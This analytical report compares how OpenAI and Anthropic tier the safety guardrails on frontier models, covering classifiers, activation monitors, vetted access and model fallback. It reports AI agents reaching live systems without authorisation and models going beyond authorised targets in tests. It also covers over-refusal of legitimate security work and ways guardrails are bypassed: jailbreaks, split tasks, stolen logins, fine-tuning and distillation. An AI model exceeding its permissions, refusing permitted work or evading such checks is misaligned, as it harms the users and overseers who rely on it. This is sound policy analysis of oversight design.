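# Safety guardrails on frontier AI models: who gets fewer, and should they be removed for everyone?

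## What are a model's guardrails, and what would removing them mean?

An AI model's guardrails are the measures that limit what it will do for users once it is deployed. Company documents usually call them safeguards. Developers build some guardrails into the model by training it to decline certain requests, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Other guardrails run outside the model on the company's servers, where the company can switch them off for one customer without retraining the model. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, each now offer their own models with different guardrails to different people, and keep the least restricted versions for users they have vetted.

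Most of the dispute over these limits concerns hacking and biology, where much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page from early 2026, gives the example of penetration testing, in which a tester breaks into a system with the owner's permission, using the techniques a criminal would use. *Frontier Mitigations*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives an example from biology. Training data about pathogens lets a model assist with vaccine development, but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen.

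Whether an alarming answer matters depends on its uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what they could get from other sources. A model that repeats a published recipe provides little uplift. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes uplift in hacking as a reduction in the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs to find flaws, build reliable exploits and sustain an intrusion.

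A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own rules require stronger guardrails. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company commits not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) similarly describes thresholds across the industry as points where a developer may pause deployment or further development until mitigations are in place. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that, given suitable tools, the model can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and develop new attacks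 on them without human direction. How much of this ability a particular user can access depends on the guardrails.

### One request, followed through the layers

Suppose a security engineer asks for a working exploit for a known flaw, meaning code that proves an attacker could use the flaw. Engineers use such code to decide which patches to install first. A criminal wants the same code and may ask for it in the same words. This section follows the request mostly through OpenAI's system, because OpenAI has described its layers of guardrails in unusual detail. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes similar layers, from written policy, training and testing to real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse.

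The account check happens before the user types anything, when the company's software has only a record of who they are: whether they have verified their identity, whether they belong to an approved organisation, and whether earlier behaviour has marked the account as risky. The result sets how strict the later layers will be. Approved defenders get looser checks through Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work. Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a stricter setting under which Astra refuses most requests for dual-use cyber help. The account check runs outside the model, but OpenAI trained this stricter setting into Astra's weights, and the account system only turns it on. A stolen login defeats the whole layer, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced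 that individual Daybreak users would need hardware security keys from September 1.

The request then goes to a classifier, a separate AI system that flags likely misuse. OpenAI runs a fast classifier on every conversation that only checks whether the topic falls under biology and chemistry or under cybersecurity. An exploit request falls under cybersecurity, so it goes on to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model compares the material with a taxonomy of threats and can block the response. OpenAI has also used rerouting as an alternative to blocking. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early 2026, it sent flagged traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Both classifiers run outside the model that answers the request.

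A classifier has little to go on besides the text. It cannot check whether the engineer is allowed to attack the machine, so it has to filter requests by subject. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, anyone can ask Anthropic's public models for a secure code review or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. Filtering by subject also blocks some legitimate requests. Helton (2026) gives a single anecdotal example of such a false positive in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In April, Helton asked Anthropic's coding tool about interesting patterns in some new configuration options for git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, and the tool returned a notice that the request had triggered cyber restrictions.

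If the request gets through, the model itself may still decline it because of refusal training, which is built into its weights. The model sees the whole conversation, so it can respond to context that a quick topical filter ignores. But it can be jailbroken with prompts built to get around the training. OpenAI tests this layer with the production safeguards switched off. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, refused 59.0% and Astra refused 91.5%. This somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking earlier models, although half came from an attacker whose output it had kept out of the training data. Even so, roughly one attack in twelve got past Astra's training, which is why OpenAI adds other safeguards. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers so that a trick that works on one is less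 likely to work on the other.

Another check runs while the model writes its answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. If they suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then either resumes or ends the answer. This layer can catch a disguised request for an exploit that a check on the question alone might miss, because the answer still has to contain the exploit. Like the other layers, it is separate from the model, but this one depends more on the specific model because OpenAI must train new classifiers to read each model's activations.

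In the last layer, automated systems and sometimes human reviewers look back at what an account has done over time. Checks on single messages cannot do this, and it matters because a user can build an attack from steps that are each permissible, spread over several sessions or accounts. One exploit request from our engineer would probably go unnoticed, but repeated attempts to chain exploits together could lead to extra monitoring, a stricter configuration, a prompt to apply for trusted access, or a ban. This review happens entirely outside the model's weights. It cannot undo the release of an exploit the model has already delivered, and it requires the company to keep records that some users would rather it did not have.

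OpenAI's figures show that nearly all the blocking of requests like our engineer's happens outside the model itself. The company states that Daybreak Blue, the programme's basic tier, removes the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its developer page lists the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, so the weights are the same and only the checks differ. With Daybreak Blue, Sol's completion rate on requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, which is what our engineer wants, rises from 5% to 90%.

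The same change has little effect on harder requests. In OpenAI's internal test of exploit chains, authentication bypasses and other advanced tasks, it raises Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Those refusals are in the weights, so OpenAI had to train another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to get past them. That model completes 95.0%. These are the company's tests of its own products, and "removes" is a little strong, because OpenAI still monitors trusted users and blocks the highest-risk categories. But the gap between the two results is far too large for these details to explain.

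### Five kinds of mitigation

A user can encounter all the layers above. The Frontier Model Forum's classification also includes measures that act before a model is deployed or outside the company.

| Kind of mitigation | Example | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting capability | Filtering material on weapons development out of the training data | A user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or through further training |
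| Shaping behaviour | Training the model on examples of refusals | Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo it |
| Detection and intervention | A classifier that reads requests and answers | An attacker can split a task into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts |
| Access control | Identity checks and tiers of access | An attacker can get in through a vetted user, and the checks cost users privacy |
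| Supporting outside defences | Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Threat information shared with defenders can serve attackers as a roadmap |

Limiting what a model learns would limit what anyone could extract from it, but much of the dangerous knowledge is dual-use. The Forum's report concludes that removing all such material from the training data would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security, and that dangerous abilities can still emerge from combinations of harmless data. Developers therefore rely more on measures applied after training. They build a model that can write exploits and then try to control who gets them, which makes it possible to remove the guardrails.

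Unlike the other safeguards, outside defences do not depend on the model refusing anything. If a company dropped every guardrail, DNA suppliers could still screen orders and software makers could still patch flaws. Much of the disagreement over removal is about how much protection those defences could provide.

### Four things "remove the guardrails" can mean

People who want the guardrails removed may be asking for any of four changes. Each change would let a model answer different requests, and a company can reverse some of them much more easily than others.

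A company could switch off its system-level checks for everyone. This would be roughly Daybreak Blue without the vetting. Judging by the figures for Sol, anyone could immediately get a proof-of-concept exploit about nine times in ten, but the model would still refuse nearly all of the advanced requests. The company would still hold the weights, so it could turn the checks back on if things went badly.

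System-level checks can also catch a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for, so removing them would add risk even without malicious users. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) describes three tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A third party had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, and the models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards. OpenAI had a similar incident, in which its AI exploited Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, judging by retrospective tests, the company's production safeguards at the time would have prevented it.

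Releasing a version trained to refuse less differs from switching off the checks because it changes the weights. The clearest example is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to vetted users, as it does the model's successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced on November 5, 2026. Opening one of these models to the public would unlock advanced requests, which switching off the checks barely does. It would also give the public some extra skill, since OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at exploit development as well as to refuse less. A company could release such a model and keep its classifiers running, so each proposal needs its own argument.

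Narrowing the list of blocked topics is a more modest change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* sorted blocked cyber requests into "prohibited use," which had little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware, and "high risk dual use," which had legitimate defensive applications, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. A company could stop blocking the dual-use group but keep blocking ransomware, with every layer still in place. It could also narrow the list by field. OpenAI's extra restrictions on dual-use help cover both chained exploit development and troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, and someone could consistently want the first restriction lifted and the second kept. Much of the public argument overlooks this option because it treats the guardrails as all or nothing.

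Publishing the weights is the most far-reaching of the four proposals. Anyone could download the model and run it on their own hardware, without account checks, classifiers or log review unless they chose to install them. The model would keep its refusal training, but further training can remove it, often cheaply. Unlike the other three proposals, publication could not be reversed, because the company could not take the model back.

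### Public release with the guardrails on

None of these four things happened when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026. The model was above the company's own Critical threshold, but OpenAI strengthened the guardrails for the release and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, giving them first to a group of testers and then to a wider set of defenders. Astra completes 92% of proof-of-concept exploit requests with Daybreak Blue, but the standard version completes 2.4%, a lower rate than the weaker Sol. The engineer with the known flaw would therefore find it slightly harder to get the exploit from standard Astra than from Sol.

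OpenAI also kept guardrails on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November and which also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the model's resistance to jailbreaks had declined. The presence or absence of harm since these releases is evidence about powerful models with guardrails on, and it cannot settle what the same models would do without them.

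## How does OpenAI vary the guardrails between models and users?

How strictly OpenAI treats a cyber request depends on which model the user has chosen and what the company knows about the user. In February 2026 OpenAI had one pilot programme for vetted defenders. By the end of November its help page named twelve models, and a defender with a single approval could get an exploit from one of them and a refusal from another.

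### From a pilot programme to GPT-6 Cyber

The pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, started on February 5 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Restrictions on cyber requests had hindered good-faith work, so OpenAI began checking the person as well as the request. Individuals who verified their identity had fewer requests blocked, and a small number of organisations could ask for models that refused less. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted defenders to have its best models first, because many developers would soon offer models that could hack, some of them open-weight. From the start, OpenAI prohibited even approved users from stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission.

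On April 14 OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and is trained to analyse compiled software for flaws without seeing the source code. OpenAI gave it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and also to government testers in the United States and Britain. Meanwhile, it was expanding ordinary trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI justified the difference in treatment by saying that it expected its current type of safeguards to be good enough for a broad release of stronger general models, but thought that models trained to be permissive would need tighter control.

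GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with two requests. The first is for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw. Standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions, while the same model with trusted access wrote the exploit. The second is to try the exploit on a live machine, which GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused to do and GPT-5.5-Cyber did. OpenAI chose these examples, but they suggest that the boundary between the top two levels is somewhere between proving that a flaw is real and attacking a running system.

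In June OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partner organisations could use it at first, and that it reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, up from 81.8% for the preview.

In August OpenAI split trusted access into two tiers under the Daybreak name. Blue, the basic tier, covered general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Red covered models trained for security work. In OpenAI's tests, the newest of the security models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but worse at an open-ended task of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the weaker result to reports that sometimes lacked detail. Sol with Blue also did better on a harder exploit-writing benchmark when each attempt was limited to 300 turns. A security team that stayed on Blue therefore gave up little skill, but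 it didn't get help with requests that Sol would refuse.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and gave testers first access to its advanced cyber abilities. Before the release, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately intended.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, initially to a select group of Red customers, and API requests to it must come from approved networks by default (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, like Astra, whereas it had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High. Also on November 5, the company began opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer.

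Because GPT-6 Cyber will agree to most exploit requests, OpenAI also trained it to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. To test this, the company gave models a hard task surrounded by easily hacked services that they had no permission to touch, a set-up that draws on the Hugging Face break-in. Without any safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions added, OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. This is good evidence that the model will rarely stray on its own, but much weaker evidence that the training would stop a dishonest customer, who could presumably name a target they have no right to attack, which the model would then treat as authorised.

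### What each tier gets now

The table follows OpenAI's current Daybreak help page. "Standard" covers everyone without Daybreak approval and approved users who have not switched Daybreak on. "Reduced refusals" is OpenAI's term for fewer cyber guardrails.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier supported general models | Standard guardrails | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
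| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard guardrails | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard guardrails | Standard guardrails, unless the user's workspace also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard guardrails | Standard guardrails | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for customers who already have access |
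| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

The middle column has changed most. When OpenAI launched Blue in August, it lowered refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship. Blue customers who use GPT-6.2 Astra today get the same guardrails as the general public. As the models have become more capable, OpenAI has lifted guardrails for fewer people.

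On Sol, Blue removes most of the blocks on a security engineer's requests for a working exploit. On Astra, an engineer whose workspace has only Blue approval gets the standard guardrails and cannot turn on the setting that produced OpenAI's much-improved figures for Astra with Blue. The engineer has to choose between Astra, the stronger model, with standard guardrails and Sol, an older model, with fewer.

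The exception for Astra covers only Blue users whose employer or team already has Red approval, so it doesn't help independent researchers. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may hold it as an exception. Access for individuals has also narrowed since August, when the company described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations.

The most likely reason for the change is ability, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both meet the company's Critical threshold. But the help page does not explain the cutoff, and ability may not be the only reason. GPT-6 Sol allows reduced refusals with Blue, but the next version, GPT-6.1 Sol, does not.

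Another possibility is that Blue customers have to wait. OpenAI said before Astra's launch that Blue access would come later, and Riley reports that on November 5 it was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. About two weeks later, in an earlier version of its help page, OpenAI still limited reduced refusals on Astra to Red customers and told Blue customers it was working on extending them. By the end of the month the exception for Red-approved workspaces had appeared. OpenAI has been loosening its rules on Astra slowly, and nearly three months after release, most of the loosening that Blue customers had been led to expect had not reached them. By then GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card is dated November 17 (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026), had replaced the earlier Astra as OpenAI's leading model, with no exception for Blue.

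In April, OpenAI expected to keep tight control of models trained to be permissive and to be more relaxed about general ones. That forecast was only partly right. OpenAI did release its strongest general models broadly, but a customer who wants fewer guardrails on GPT-6.2 Astra now needs the same Red approval as one who wants GPT-5.6-Cyber.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then has to turn on a switch that is off by default. Requests that do not specify a setting used to run at the highest Daybreak tier the customer held, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, they get standard guardrails. This change makes slightly more work for security teams, but a company is less likely to run all its routine traffic with reduced guardrails by accident.

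### A stricter setting for risky accounts

OpenAI also turns on stricter guardrails for accounts it assesses as higher risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an adjustable refusal boundary, so the same weights can behave differently between accounts. The company has also widened the context its monitoring systems examine for these higher-risk accounts, which should help them catch an attack built up from small steps.

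OpenAI can make Astra stricter for one account with a switch, but it used a separate model to loosen Sol's trained refusals. It could perhaps have trained a permissive setting into its public models as well. One plausible reason not to is that the setting would be an obvious target for jailbreaking, since everyone can use those models.

Astra has a similar adjustable boundary for biology. OpenAI reports that with it switched on, Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 on the company's measure of safe responses. That score doesn't measure how often the stricter setting refuses harmless questions, and those refusals are the main drawback for anyone the system has wrongly put in the higher-risk group.

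Mistakes of this kind seem hard to avoid. In cybersecurity, repeated attempts to chain exploits and large-scale searches for vulnerabilities can count against an account, but professional vulnerability researchers do these things as well as criminals. OpenAI concedes that enforcement by account is coarse and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work, so it steers such users towards trusted access. The same requests can therefore lead to a stricter model for one person and a looser one for another, depending on whether OpenAI has approved their application. The exact thresholds vary between products and change over time, so a researcher cannot easily tell how close they are to one.

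A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models sends all its users' requests through its own account, so one malicious user could get the whole app restricted. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user so that it can act against the person responsible rather than the whole app.

### What the completion-rate test measures

OpenAI's clearest measure of the difference between the tiers is the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, an internal test it introduced in August. The test's requests include building exploit chains (several flaws combined into one attack), bypassing authentication (getting in without a valid login) and escalating privileges (giving a limited account more control). The score is the share of requests to which the model responds, so it measures compliance more than skill. A model could in principle score well with exploits that do not work.

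| Model and access | What OpenAI changed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Switched off system-level guardrails | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Trained the model mainly to be more permissive | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Trained the model to refuse less and to be better at some specialised tasks | 95.0% |

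Blue barely changes Sol's result because it leaves the trained refusals in place. The September results for Astra fit the same pattern, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of these requests even with Blue.

A request has to get past both the classifiers and the model. If the model refuses 98% of requests on its own, the classifiers have almost nothing left to block, so the half-point difference doesn't prove that they are weak. They would matter far more against a jailbreak that had already got the model to comply.

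Refusal training can be hard to undo. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber specifically to be permissive and gave it only to vetted defenders, yet it still left more than four in ten requests uncompleted. Security researchers complained about this, and OpenAI presents GPT-5.6-Cyber as its response. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. In one of OpenAI's published comparisons, a user asks for a tool that gets around an operating system's protection for stored passwords. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol with or without Blue.

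The test provides very little information about everyday defensive work. OpenAI designed it to measure what Red adds, so it concentrates on requests that Sol is most likely to refuse. In August, Axios reported the results for Sol, Sol with Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber. A reader who saw only those results could easily conclude that Blue was almost useless.

The Astra system card, published three weeks later, describes Blue very differently. Blue raised the completion rate to 100% for both Sol and Astra on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities, which is the core of most defenders' work. In red-teaming, where security staff attack their own organisation with permission to find its weaknesses, it raised Sol's completion rate from 8% to 66% and Astra's from 7.4% to 76.9%. These gains are similar in size to the jump in proof-of-concept exploits.

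Blue is therefore valuable to a team that mostly finds, proves and fixes flaws, but of little use to one that needs full exploit chains. It is still trained to refuse the most dangerous tasks, so a mistake in vetting a customer or a stolen login exposes fewer dangerous capabilities. None of these tests measures how often real defenders make each kind of request.

### What Daybreak Red does not remove

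Red customers still have guardrails. According to the help page, Daybreak does not remove all safeguards or refusals, and some blocks can appear even with Red. OpenAI also still monitors for misuse and blocks the highest-risk categories of help. Astra has a separate monitor that checks for harmful actions the user did not ask for, such as moving sensitive data without permission. It runs for outside users whenever Astra is using tools, and it can pause or end a conversation.

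OpenAI also wants to see how its most permissive models are used. Some business customers have Zero Data Retention, which restricts what OpenAI keeps from their requests, but Daybreak approval does not include it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it said that permissive models might come with limits on uses it could not see. Customers with Zero Data Retention must now set up a feature called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

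Even after approval, Red users may test only systems that they own or that the owner has authorised them to test, and OpenAI's policy treats going beyond that authorisation as abuse. The rule depends heavily on customers' honesty. Monitoring and the threat of losing access help enforce it, but they work best after something has already gone wrong.

A company with Red also cannot resell it, build it into a product or let outside users send requests through it. OpenAI makes an exception for members of its separate partner programme. Axios names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the firms that can build the models into security products and managed services. Organisations that have never applied to OpenAI can then use the models' abilities through these firms, which become partly responsible for preventing misuse.

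## How do Anthropic, Google and xAI separate public from restricted versions?

Anthropic offers its strongest model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos, which only vetted users get. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two have the same weights. Fable runs with extra classifiers, and when one flags a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

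The versions released in November also share a single underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic can therefore turn Fable into Mythos for one customer by changing the safeguards, and reverse the change just as easily, without needing a separately trained model like GPT-5.6-Cyber.

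### What happens to a diverted request

Suppose the security engineer asks Fable 5.2 for an exploit for a known flaw. The classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and Claude's memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, warns that content the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

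Anthropic described the check for hacking in June, when it launched Fable 5. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, a language model trained on examples of harmful exchanges, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long tasks in which the model works on its own, because these make widespread abuse possible. The check can trigger well into such a task. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, it triggered after an average of 27 turns.

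Anthropic's apps then rerun the engineer's request on Claude Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. The engineer sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the engineer switches it back. Fable may then divert the next message too, because the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that request first.

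The switch leaves the engineer with a much less skilled model. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

Opus has its own guardrails, so it may also block a request diverted from Fable. If it does, the engineer can reword the request or apply to the Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic reduces the cyber guardrails for approved defenders. In June, Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 with this approval for dual-use security work.

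Users can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation. Developers who reach Fable through the API, which connects their own software to the model, get no fallback unless they set one up. The API returns a reason for the refusal, but with the standard web code for a successful request, so a developer whose software only checks for error codes could easily mistake a block for an ordinary reply.

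Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, partly to make probing its classifiers for weaknesses more expensive. When a classifier blocks a request before any output, the user pays if that classifier covers biology, distillation or advanced AI development, but not if it covers hacking. Anthropic says it charges for the categories with the lowest false positive rates, which implies that its hacking classifier blocks harmless requests more often.

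### Distillation and AI development

Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Anthropic cited distillation as a reason for guardrails when it launched Fable 5, saying it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries. The copier could release those abilities without adequate guardrails. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* adds that distillers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts.

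Distillation is harder for a classifier to detect than exploits are. An exploit is dangerous by itself, but a distiller can collect answers that are harmless individually and only cause harm in large numbers. Falling back to a weaker model is also less suitable for distillation, since that model's answers can be used for training too. In June, Anthropic sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8. It now blocks, with no fallback, requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy.

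With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also began blocking a technique that distillers used to extract Claude's thinking. API customers could edit what Claude had previously written in a conversation while keeping the record of its thinking. New API accounts can't do this. Existing accounts will lose the option with future models, which will break a small number of customers' integrations.

Another classifier covers a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train one across many machines. Anthropic is concerned about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it says it is uncertain how severe the risk is. Within two days of launch, Anthropic changed this guardrail to use the same kind of fallback as the others.

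Both guardrails also protect Anthropic's business. Its terms of service already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, and a company that didn't care about safety would still have good reason to block the same requests. The safety argument could still be right, because a copied model without guardrails would undo much of what the classifiers on hacking and biology achieve. But outsiders should probably want more evidence for these two restrictions than for the others, because Anthropic would gain from them even if the risk were small.

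### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said it hoped to offer all its users the same level of ability once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

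Anthropic could release the model because it had new classifiers, not because the model had become less dangerous. It told Glasswing members to expect Mythos 5 to be about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too broad so that it could release Fable quickly. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

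| Version | What the public version diverts | Model that answers instead | Who can get the restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | No public version | None | Glasswing members |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Most hacking, biology and chemistry requests, suspected distillation, some AI development | Opus 4.8 | Glasswing members, with a small biology programme planned |
| Fable 5 after the biology update (August) | As before, but with far fewer blocks on health and educational questions | Opus 5 for biology | Vetted users |
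| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Exploits, penetration testing and scans of compiled software, but no longer all searches for flaws | Opus 4.8 for hacking, Opus 5 for biology | A set of US organisations at first |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | High-risk hacking tasks and most biology research | Opus 4.8 for hacking, Opus 5 for biology | Applicants approved through two verification programmes |

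Anthropic has mostly loosened Fable's guardrails since June. The exception is a new cyber classifier, which Anthropic added when Fable 5 returned after a suspension. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic made the clearest change in what the public may do with Fable 5.1, when it began letting everyone use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. It still diverts vulnerability scans of compiled software, which OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to perform. Anthropic doesn't explain why it treats compiled software differently, but the distinction seems sensible. People who maintain a program normally have its source code, while an attacker studying someone else's commercial product often has only the compiled version. The rule therefore favours owners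 without requiring them to prove who they are, but it also blocks honest researchers who examine other companies' products.

The same general approach continued in November. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust.

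Anthropic has updated the fallback model for biology but still sends hacking requests to Opus 4.8, probably because the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are too good at hacking. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, models try to find 1,829 published vulnerabilities again. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off, more than the 78.3% found by Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricts to vetted users. Anthropic now also diverts some requests from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

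A fallback model only protects people if it is clearly less dangerous than the model it replaces. If Anthropic keeps Opus 4.8 as the fallback for that reason, the gap between what Fable can do and what people with diverted requests get will widen with every new version of Fable.

### What Mythos users still cannot do

Mythos also has guardrails, which depend on why Anthropic approved the user. In June, Anthropic lifted the cyber limits for Glasswing members. The same day, it announced a biology programme that would lift the biology and chemistry limits but keep the cyber ones. A vaccine researcher in that programme who asked for an exploit would face the same cyber limits as the public. Anthropic described the Glasswing version as Fable with the cyber safeguards lifted, so a bank's security team that asked about virology would presumably be diverted.

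Anthropic has since described the biology programme more cautiously. In June it spoke of removing the biology and chemistry safeguards. By Fable 5.1 the programme was called the Life Sciences Verification Program, and it offered Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development while keeping all other safeguards in place. This sounds more like narrowing the biology and chemistry safeguards than removing them.

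Mythos and Fable share the same weights, so vetted users also get any refusals Anthropic has trained into them. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests for coding and computer use about as often as the public models Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

Anthropic also wants to be able to review what its strongest models have done, so in June it began keeping all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promised not to train new models on this data. After customers objected, Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still lists 30-day retention as the default for Mythos. Until the safeguards are available, eligible security customers with existing zero-retention agreements can keep them, while OpenAI has a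 stricter rule for GPT-6 Cyber.

Some companies can use Mythos without being vetted for it. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, runs on Mythos 5.2, and Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Security even if they are outside the Cyber Verification Program. The product limits what customers can ask for. They get a list of flaws and proposed fixes, which is most of what a typical software company needs, but they can't direct the model at another company's network. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so this restriction works best when customers scan only code they own.

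### Google and xAI

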